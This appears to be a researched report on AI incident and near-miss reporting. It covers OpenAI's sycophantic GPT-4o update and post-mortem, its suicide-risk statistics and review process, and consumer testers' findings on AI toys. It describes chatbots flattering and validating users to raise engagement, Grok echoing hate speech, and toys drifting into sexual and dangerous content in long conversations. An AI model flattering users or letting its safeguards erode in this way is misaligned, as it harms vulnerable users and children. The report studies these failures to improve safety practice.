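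Only the expert testers noticed a problem, and accounts differ on how clearly they described it. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found the new version too eager to validate users and had created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result, in which case OpenAI's version is accurate but makes the warning sound vaguer than it was.

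OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update. Its post-mortem attributes the decision to positive signals from trial users. Four employees told the newspaper more specifically that those users were more likely to come back every day, a measure that had become important to the product team. A company can in good faith read return visits as a sign of usefulness, but people also return to a chatbot that flatters them.

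OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch. A basic test might show the model the same weak essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise. Its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

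### Was it a near-miss?

On 2 May 2025, the update could reasonably be called a near-miss. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could affect mental health or encourage risky actions, but it mentioned nobody who had been hurt. Complaints from outside the system had led OpenAI to withdraw the update, which broadly fits the AI Incident Database's rule for near harm. But the complaints came only from users who had recognised the flattery.

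The lack of known injuries was weak evidence that nobody had been harmed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If half of them used the new version during those few days and it led one in a million to harm, 250 people would have been harmed. OpenAI was also poorly placed to find them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

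The withdrawal may not have removed the hazard either. The newspaper reported that OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because reverting to an older one would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* dates the restored version to November 2024, and OpenAI's posts do not identify it. If the newspaper is right, the rollback ended the extreme sycophancy but left a milder form in place for months.

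The problem had begun before the update. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a forum commentary, pointed to reports that ChatGPT had been reinforcing users' delusions for some time. By November 2025, the New York Times had identified nearly 50 people who experienced mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases span far more than the few days of the April update, and a crisis during a conversation does not prove that the chatbot caused it.

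The lawsuits likewise concern GPT-4o in general. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, and seven more suits followed on 6 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs in those seven allege OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined these eight suits with four later ones. Five of the first eight concern deaths, and the other three come from people who say ChatGPT caused their delusions. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that all eight allege harm from GPT-4o in or after April 2025, but the lawyers' case summaries do not link any injury to the withdrawn update.

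Raine probably died before that update. He began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, and according to an account on the website of Edelson, his family's law firm, he died less than three weeks before OpenAI's explanation, which came about a week after the launch. His case, the best known of them, may therefore show something about GPT-4o, but it probably cannot show what the April update did.

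OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported. The ruling does not establish that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

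The litigation has grown since then. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that by July 2026 OpenAI faced about two dozen suits and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Eight state attorneys general sued on 14 October, following Florida in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states also cite sycophancy in some of its models as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement. Liability was still unresolved on 1 December 2026, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

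Whether the episode counts as a near-miss therefore depends partly on where the event begins and ends. The April update alone can still be classed as one, although nobody has shown that it hurt no one. If a court finds that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to a death, the model's behaviour during 2025 was an incident, and the April update was the part of it that users noticed. An editor could reasonably have labelled the update a near-miss on the evidence available in May 2025, but might now have to change that label. A useful record would give the label's date and the evidence behind it, so that later readers don't mistake an early judgement for a finding that nobody was harmed.

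### What other companies could use

The post-mortem includes much of what was missing from the AI Incident Database's entry on the Pak'nSave meal-bot. It identifies the product, the suspected cause, the checks that failed and the people whose doubts proved justified. Other developers could learn from it, for example, to test changes in combination and not to rely on user approval to detect a fault that users enjoy. It also shows that changing the system prompt can reduce the damage while a slower rollback begins. This is especially useful to small vendors, which can change their own instructions to a rented model.

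OpenAI also committed to changes that outsiders could later ask about. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

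But the posts leave out most of the evidence that another company would need to check the explanation. They omit the weights of the reward signals, the size of the A/B test, the margin by which users preferred the new version, the wording of the emergency system prompt, and any sycophancy test that others could run. They also do not specify whether vendors that paid to use GPT-4o in their own products had received the same version, so a company with a companion app could not tell from the posts whether its customers had been exposed.

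The posts also contain no conversations and no estimate of how many people the update harmed. Privacy is a good reason to withhold conversations, but OpenAI could have written artificial examples that showed the same fault. The company may have had no estimate to publish, since it was not yet looking for distress in conversations, and its later counts of risky conversations cover a different period. If it did not know how many people were harmed, saying so would have kept readers from assuming the number was low.

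OpenAI may have had legal reasons to be cautious. The states that sued in October 2026 cite its own admissions about a different episode, which involved its AI agents. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to write mostly about its process and say little about the victims.

### Signs of learning

There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI itself improved. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. By then, OpenAI had also had months of complaints and a lawsuit to learn from, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the April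 post-mortem alone.

The commercial pressure behind the original decision continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI has also let users choose a friendlier personality. These steps don't prove that the old fault returned, but they made it more important to have a test whose results take precedence over favourable usage figures.

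It is harder to tell whether other developers learned anything from the post-mortem. The natural place to look is their system cards, which describe a model's safety tests at a major launch. A sycophancy test in another company's card would be only weak evidence, because Anthropic had such a test three years before OpenAI's update. A card that cited the episode, or described a new test of how reward signals interact, would be much more convincing. System cards can also miss this kind of failure altogether. OpenAI published them for big launches and considered the April update a small one.

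A related fault appeared at another company two months later, when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on 8 July 2025. Because the posts were public and abusive, this was an incident rather than a near-miss. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying model, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). In a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI traced the behaviour to three lines of instructions, which told Grok not to fear offending people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its replies engaging. As a result, Grok had reinforced the views of users in the same thread, including hate speech. xAI's account is more useful than OpenAI's in one respect, because it gives the exact wording of those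 lines, which any vendor can compare with its own system prompt. But it gives much less detail about the company's process, and does not describe the checks that preceded the update or explain why they missed the problem. The causes also differed, since OpenAI had changed the training and xAI only the instructions. Still, both companies had pushed a chatbot to please its audience, and a vendor that took this broader lesson from OpenAI's post-mortem would have had reason to test an instruction to "keep it engaging" before releasing it.

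## OpenAI's counts of conversations about suicide

When OpenAI withdrew its flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, its investigators were not yet looking for users in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025), published six months later, estimates how many users showed signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania, or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The estimates show how much a large company can learn from its own logs, but they count people at risk, and identifying near-misses requires a count of ChatGPT's bad replies.

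### The weekly shares

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to the signs of each kind of distress and to good and bad replies. Outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. The company then estimated how often the signs appeared in real conversations. The Australian Psychological Society converted two of the resulting shares into numbers of people, assuming 800 million weekly users. The third number comes from the same calculation.

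| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because some users show more than one sign. In the first row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The weekly figures don't measure how many different people are affected in a year, since the same users may return every week.

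OpenAI described these counts as initial estimates and warned that they could change materially. It did not disclose how many conversations it had examined or how often its detection was wrong.

OpenAI does not seem to have published newer shares. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, put weekly users at more than 900 million. If the suicide share had stayed the same, that would mean about 1.35 million people a week, but OpenAI did not say whether it had.

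### Scores for the replies

OpenAI also measured how ChatGPT answered. It updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and compared the new version with older ones in three ways.

| Subject | Fall in bad replies, real traffic | Fall in bad replies, clinicians' ratings | Automated test score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
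| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

A "bad" reply here is one that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guides or that clinicians judged undesirable. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the baseline in the other two columns is the August version of GPT-5.

More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists among them rated more than 1,800 replies, and any two raters agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the ratings are informative, but the experts often disagreed about what ChatGPT should have written.

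The clinicians also found less improvement than the automated grader did. On psychosis and mania, the automated failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, whereas the clinicians found only 39% fewer bad replies. The two evaluations used different baselines and may have used different conversations, which could explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and build the automated grader, so the model could have learned to satisfy the guides without satisfying psychiatrists to the same degree.

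OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further gains. Safe replies in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm "improved by 50%". The paper gives no starting score, so this could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

### Which figures count near-misses

OpenAI's weekly shares measure hazards, because a conversation in which someone describes a suicide plan is a hazard whatever ChatGPT replies. The person may have had the plan long before opening the app, and a good reply may help.

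The test scores don't count near-misses either, because no user in danger received the test replies. They measure a flaw, the model's tendency to answer badly, and they overstate how often bad answers occur in ordinary use because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the tests.

Only the real-traffic column covers bad replies to actual users, and OpenAI published it as a percentage fall with no starting number. If 5% of the 1.2 million users in the first row had received a bad reply each week, a 65% fall would reduce the number of affected users from 60,000 to 21,000. If 0.1% had, the number would fall from 1,200 to 420. The published figure fits both cases. OpenAI must have had an estimate of the underlying rate to calculate the percentage fall.

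Even that rate would be an imprecise measure of near-misses. It would count a reply that omits a helpline the same as one that encourages a suicide, since neither fully complies, and OpenAI usually cannot see what the user did next. Some of the bad replies may have contributed to deaths, which would make them incidents rather than near-misses. Still, a count of bad replies by severity would be much closer to a near-miss record than anything in the October publication.

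### From flag to record

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the tools that scan what users write and do. OpenAI also accepts reports from users. Trained staff then read a flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case for a fuller investigation. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

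For self-harm, OpenAI introduced an optional feature in May 2026 that lets adults nominate a friend or relative for the company to alert. When the system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that an alert may follow. A small team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI may not always have reviewed conversations quickly enough. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up.

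Each step can leave a record, but reviewers mainly assess whether the user is dangerous or in danger. OpenAI's descriptions do not mention a step in which reviewers also assess whether ChatGPT answered badly and send the case to the people who train it, though one may exist. Without it, the process would record many hazards but find near-misses only by accident.

Automatic detection also misses faults. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. They found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of faults in generative AI services, compared with only 13.7% in its other cloud services. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for ordinary software.

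Those "people" include Microsoft's engineers as well as customers. Of the severe cases that Chen and colleagues examined closely, about 85% were slow service or failed deployments, 10.7% were poor-quality replies, and 3.8% were content filter malfunctions. The 38.3% therefore cannot be used to estimate how many dangerous replies OpenAI's systems miss. But the researchers found that users often reported the invalid outputs, the closest thing in the study to a bad chatbot reply.

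### Why most flags are wrong

Rare conditions are hard to detect even with a good detector, as an example with invented accuracy shows. Suppose that 1,500 of 1,000,000 users are at risk, the same 0.15% as in OpenAI's estimate. A detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

- It correctly flags 1,350 people and misses 150.
- It wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500.
- Of the 11,335 people flagged, about 12% are truly at risk.

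At 800 million users, this detector would flag about nine million people a week. Five minutes on each would occupy nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers.

A second, slower check raises the share of correct flags to 71% if it keeps 90% of the true cases and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 1,215 true and 499 false cases, but 135 more people are missed, for a total of 285. This calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both mistake dark fiction for a confession, the second removes few of those false cases.

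The same arithmetic affects published counts. A company that simply counted this detector's flags would report that 1.1% of users were at risk, more than seven times the true share. It could correct for the false flags, but only if it knew their rate very precisely. If it believed the detector wrongly flagged 1.1% of people instead of 1%, it would estimate from the same 11,335 flags that about 380 people were at risk instead of 1,500. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. It did not explain how it had corrected the 0.15%, so the figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

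With the same detector and the same share of users at risk, a companion app with 10,000 users would get only about 113 flags, few enough to handle, as with the meal-bot.

### The account OpenAI banned before Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life, the German broadcaster DW reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

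OpenAI's vice president of global policy told Canada's AI minister in a letter that an automated system had detected the account, and that human reviewers had considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned it in June 2025 but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed.

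Who made the decision, and over what objections, is in dispute. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, the Raine family's law firm, which has its own case against OpenAI. Later lawsuits allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia has also sued OpenAI over its failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

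On the facts in O'Leary's letter, the account was a hazard in June 2025, because the letter describes the user's conduct and none of ChatGPT's replies. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relays a media report that ChatGPT gave the attacker practical help and joined in violent fantasies. If that report is right, ChatGPT also gave bad replies in the months before the shooting, and OpenAI could have learned something about its model from each one before anyone was killed.

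O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago" with the help of outside experts. Users no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time, and under the new criteria the company would have referred the account. The letter is dated 26 February, so the change came well before the shooting. OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, which might have brought this one to the police in time. O'Leary does not mention such a review. It would have produced many false alarms, and the police might still have been unable to prevent the attack, but rechecking closed cases after changing a rule is a basic way to learn from them.

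In the letter, OpenAI promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic checks of the automated thresholds. In April Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". The company described its procedures in a post a few days later, and Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticised the post for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge. The AI Incident Database now holds a copy of O'Leary's letter, but it had nothing to record until eight people had died, because OpenAI had not told anyone outside the company about the flag.

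OpenAI appears to be referring more cases to law enforcement. It made over 200 referrals between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier total for comparison and did not disclose how many referrals led to charges.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, partly because they think nobody is listening. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* drew attention to OpenAI's disclosure that staff may read threatening conversations and pass them to the police. Users who learn this may stop confiding in ChatGPT, including people whom a good reply would have helped. The system also harms people it flags wrongly. Rijo reports that a man in Brazil spent 54 days in custody after a referral. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues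 that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's answers.

Others may also seek access to stored conversations. OpenAI reports that governments made 75 requests for the content of users' data in the second half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Removing names only partly protects users because, as Sidhu and colleagues note, attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from pseudonymised data.

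The safety argument for referrals relies on individual examples. In Florida, a man told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI alerted the FBI, and in August 2026 he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and two other charges, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of a USA Today story. The woman's own evidence of harassment supported the criminal case. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but few people would say OpenAI should have kept his messages private.

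The Florida file, too, contained the user's messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. That may be enough for the police, who need to know who is dangerous. A developer learning from near-misses needs ChatGPT's reply and enough of the conversation to understand it, but rarely the user's name. Privacy is therefore a serious objection to broad police referrals and to keeping identifiable conversations for years, but a weak one to publishing how many bad replies ChatGPT gave, how severe they were and how often the detector was wrong, since those totals identify nobody.

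OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, with anonymised examples of violence-related harm and data on its safeguards. It has not said which measures the reports will include. California will require counts of how often companion chatbots refer users to crisis services, but a referral usually means the chatbot responded as intended.

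## A small vendor's AI toy and the testers who found its faults

A consumer group found the faults in Kumma, a talking teddy bear, by buying one for $99 and talking to it for up to an hour at a time. OpenAI, by contrast, can look for bad replies in its own records. FoloToy, a vendor based in Singapore, built the bear on other companies' models. GPT-4o was the default in 2025, and owners could switch to another model on a website. FoloToy appears to have fixed the bear but did not explain how. A year later, testers found much the same faults in toys from other companies.

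### The 2025 tests

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, part of the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), has published an annual survey of dangerous toys for 40 years. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) was the first edition to include AI chatbots. The testers bought four toys for less than $200 each: Kumma, the wheeled robot Miko 3, Curio's stuffed rocket Grok (unrelated to xAI's chatbot), and Robot MINI, which could not stay online long enough to test.

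The researchers asked the toys where to find dangerous household objects and brought up sex, drugs and violence. They did this at the start of a conversation and again in longer sessions of ten minutes to an hour. They also said they had to leave, to see whether the toys would try to keep them talking.

No children took part. The researchers set the user's age to 5 on the Curio and Miko toys, but Kumma had no age setting. Futurism's *Bear Market* describes Kumma's user as "supposed to be a child", but Murray and colleagues do not describe anyone posing as a child.

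| Test | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dangerous objects | Plastic bags only | Plastic bags and matches | Knives, pills, matches and plastic bags |
| Adult topics, early on | Often changed the subject | Usually referred the user to a parent | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| Adult topics, long session | Kept to its limits | Remembered only a few prompts at a time | Discussed sex in explicit detail |

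Kumma's early answers were cautious. When asked about cocaine, it gave a short warning and suggested talking about something fun. But in long sessions using GPT-4o, it took up a sexual topic that a researcher had mentioned, described it in growing detail and introduced further topics unprompted.

OpenAI had acknowledged this weakness three months earlier, in August 2025, when it wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a user can approach a forbidden topic in small steps. Miko 3 avoided the problem almost by accident, because it treated most prompts as the start of a new conversation. This probably made it a duller companion, but any vendor could get some of this protection by clearing the toy's memory every few minutes.

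Kumma's most detailed instructions for lighting a match came from Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral. The OECD monitor's entry attributes them to GPT-4o and says that the toy gave them to children, so a vendor using Mistral's model could read the entry and see no reason to check its own product. With GPT-4o, Kumma had told the researchers where to find matches. Unsuitable answers from two developers' models suggest that FoloToy had added little protection of its own. Curio's rocket did much better, and Curio also listed OpenAI among the companies that handle its data, but the comparison is imperfect because Curio did not make clear which models the rocket used.

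Like Liam Hehir's bleach recipe, Kumma's answers are best described as weak near-misses, since the listener was an adult who was looking for faults.

### Off the market for about a week

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access the next day, according to the Ars Technica article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. OpenAI told Gizmodo that FoloToy had broken its rules against endangering or sexualising minors.

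FoloToy stopped selling all of its products and promised a "company-wide, end-to-end safety audit", 80 Level reported. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, also told CNN about the audit, according to Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. About a week later, FoloToy put its AI teddy bear back on sale and claimed that it now had stronger protections for children (Engadget, *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale*).

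It was unclear which model the bear now used. Futurism found two versions of GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's website, which suggested that OpenAI had restored access. Gizmodo found a statement on the site that the toys were "powered by GPT-4o". AFP, in eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, cited the site as saying that the bear ran on ByteDance's platform Coze. The reporters may have looked on different days or at different pages. Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy had confirmed that access was restored, according to Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*.

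According to the same summary, which gives the fullest available description of the repair, FoloToy had upgraded its content moderation and child-safety protections and introduced new cloud-based rules. The company does not seem to have published the audit, the rules, the bear's old instructions or the tests it ran before resuming sales. It also did not explain why the old safeguards had failed. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of the suspension. Another toy maker could not tell from this whether to change its model, add a filter, rewrite its instructions or shorten its conversations.

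### What FoloToy and OpenAI could have seen

FoloToy could have found the fault the way PIRG did, by talking to the bear. Murray and colleagues advise parents to test an AI toy for at least an hour, because 15 minutes is not enough to find out whether its safeguards hold. A vendor can do this more easily than a parent, because it can send text directly to the model and have a second model play the child.

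It is less certain that FoloToy could have found the fault in its records. The researchers found no explanation of what data the bear collected or how long FoloToy kept it. The company advertised a dashboard to parents with the words "monitor your child's experience", but the researchers found no information there about a child's use of the toy. Curio gave parents full transcripts and kept them for up to 90 days, so a parent who owned its rocket could find a bad answer later and complain. A parent who owned Kumma had to be listening when the bear gave the answer.

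OpenAI was better placed, at least for conversations that used GPT-4o. It told PIRG that it monitored activity on its services and gave companies tools for detecting harmful content, though the researchers could not determine whether toy makers had to use them. In its statement on FoloToy, OpenAI said that its rules applied to every developer and that it enforced them, but it suspended the company only after PIRG had published its findings. OpenAI had presumably missed the conversations or not connected them with a toy, even though FoloToy's product page named GPT-4o.

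The connection may have been hard to make. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models, but it lets other companies put those models in toys for much younger children. da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* describes a March 2026 PIRG report that found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's technology. Major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card, and PIRG's researchers built teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes. If OpenAI asked each new customer whether children would use the product, it would know whose conversations to check first and where to send warnings.

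Neither company is known to have warned other toy makers about Kumma. OpenAI had a business relationship with many of them and could have described the fault without naming FoloToy. FoloToy had less reason to help its competitors and no obvious place to send a report. In practice, PIRG warned them through a public report and the press coverage that followed.

### The same faults a year later

Kumma improved. When PIRG repeated some of its tests in December 2025, the bear no longer explained sexual fetishes or how to light matches, according to the Ars Technica article. PIRG said that FoloToy had changed the toy after its audit but warned that the industry's wider problems remained, as Combs (2025) reported. In PIRG's 2026 tests, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*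 (2026). The 2026 result is more persuasive because the bear had previously failed in long sessions. However, FoloToy knew roughly what PIRG would ask and could have prepared for those questions specifically.

Two of the seven toys that PIRG tested in 2026 gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous items. GoLabs' AI Panda listed ten places in the house to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, which the company markets for children as young as three, gave directions to bleach, batteries and plastic bags. The filters in both toys became less reliable as conversations went on, as Kumma's had a year earlier.

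PIRG had already found in 2025 that Alilo's bunny gave sexually explicit answers, and that December a spokesperson told NBC News that Alilo was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". In 2026 PIRG concluded that Alilo had not done enough. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that NBC News, in its own tests, easily got a plush cat from Contixo to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail.

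FoloToy therefore seems to have learned from the incident, but other vendors seem to have learned little from it. GoLabs could have learned from any account of Kumma that long conversations were risky, but not which repair had worked. Lack of information may not fully explain the failures, since Alilo had PIRG's findings about its own bunny and still did not fix the toy. A small vendor may also lack the money or the will to act. But if FoloToy had published its repair, a willing competitor might have avoided a good deal of trial and error.

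Retailers and legislators responded more forcefully, but mostly acted against AI toys as a group. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (OPB, 2025) had reported a warning from the advocacy group Fairplay about lost privacy, false friendship and less time for human contact. These harms could affect a child even if the toy never mentioned knives. In November 2026, Fairplay and more than 150 other organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. The coalition had counted more than 50 on Amazon's American site. Many of the listings promoted a toy for three-year-olds but gave its age setting as 16 to 18.

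By early December Amazon had removed toys from Alilo, GoLabs, Contixo, Curio, Miko and several other brands, according to Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026). Amazon said that brands needed its approval before selling AI toys and had to meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Walmart and Macy's had taken similar steps about two weeks earlier, but eBay had not followed, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026).

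California went further and passed a law that will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16, Belsky (2026) reported in *When a toy becomes a friend*. The ban will last four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*, and will start on 1 January, according to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

These measures should keep some bad toys away from children, but toy makers learn little from them about what caused the faults. Amazon removed products from Alilo, and also from Curio and Miko, whose toys had kept to their limits fairly well in 2025. Amazon may have had good reasons, such as privacy, since PIRG found in 2026 that Curio's rocket listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on. But a vendor cannot tell from a removed listing which fault to repair. Vendors could learn more from Amazon's approval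 process if the company published its tests and the common reasons for failing them. Fairplay complained that it was unclear how the process would work and asked Amazon to make it transparent.

### How often children hear such answers

PIRG's tests show that a toy can give a dangerous answer, but not how often a child receives one. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask about fetishes in the way they did, and they do not say how many conversations they held with each toy. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that 27% of the outputs in its tests of three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, were unsuitable for children. Like OpenAI's scores on difficult test conversations, however, that figure depends on what the testers chose to ask.

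A good result is also uncertain, because a toy can answer the same question differently each time. If a bear failed in 5% of long conversations, ten test conversations would reveal no fault about 60% of the time. A tester would need 59 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Holding that many by hand would take a consumer group many hours, but a vendor could run them with software.

Testers can also miss faults that arise by accident. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for people aged 17 and over. When a researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", the robot described a dance that players could do in the game, even with the user's age set to 5. The answer was harmless, but testers could not have predicted it from a list of questions about knives and drugs.

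Only records of real conversations could show how often such things happen to children. OpenAI processed the conversations that used GPT-4o, and FoloToy may have kept its own records. Searching them for words such as "knife" and "matches" would have given a rough count, but neither company appears to have published one.

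## Why small vendors seldom report

FoloToy repaired its talking bear without telling other toy makers what had gone wrong or how it had fixed the problem. That may well be normal for a small vendor, but nobody seems to have surveyed such companies about how many near-misses they have had, whom they told and why they kept quiet. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) takes its list of barriers from studies of cybersecurity and medicine, and notes that AI-specific barriers "remain underexplored". The usual explanations are therefore based on surveys of companies that use AI, on the behaviour of much larger firms, or only on what a small vendor stands to lose.

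### Noticing a near-miss and explaining it

A vendor cannot report an event it never noticed. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025), 48% of organisations monitored their working AI systems for accuracy, misuse and gradual changes in performance, but only 9% of small companies did. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because only 30% of all respondents had put generative AI into production, and a small company with no system running has nothing to monitor. Dataversity, apparently discussing the same survey, reported that 36% of small firms had someone in charge of AI governance and 41% held annual training on AI. The survey covered organisations in general, so the figures for makers of chatbots and toys could be better or worse.

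A vendor that receives a complaint may no longer have a record of the conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), which concerns systems that act on a user's behalf, lists activity logs and system documentation among the things an investigator needs. But according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026), American state laws that require developers to report safety incidents do not specify what evidence they must keep. Keeping logs costs money and makes a vendor responsible for customers' private conversations, so a small vendor has some reason to delete its logs early. Nobody seems to have measured how long small vendors keep them.

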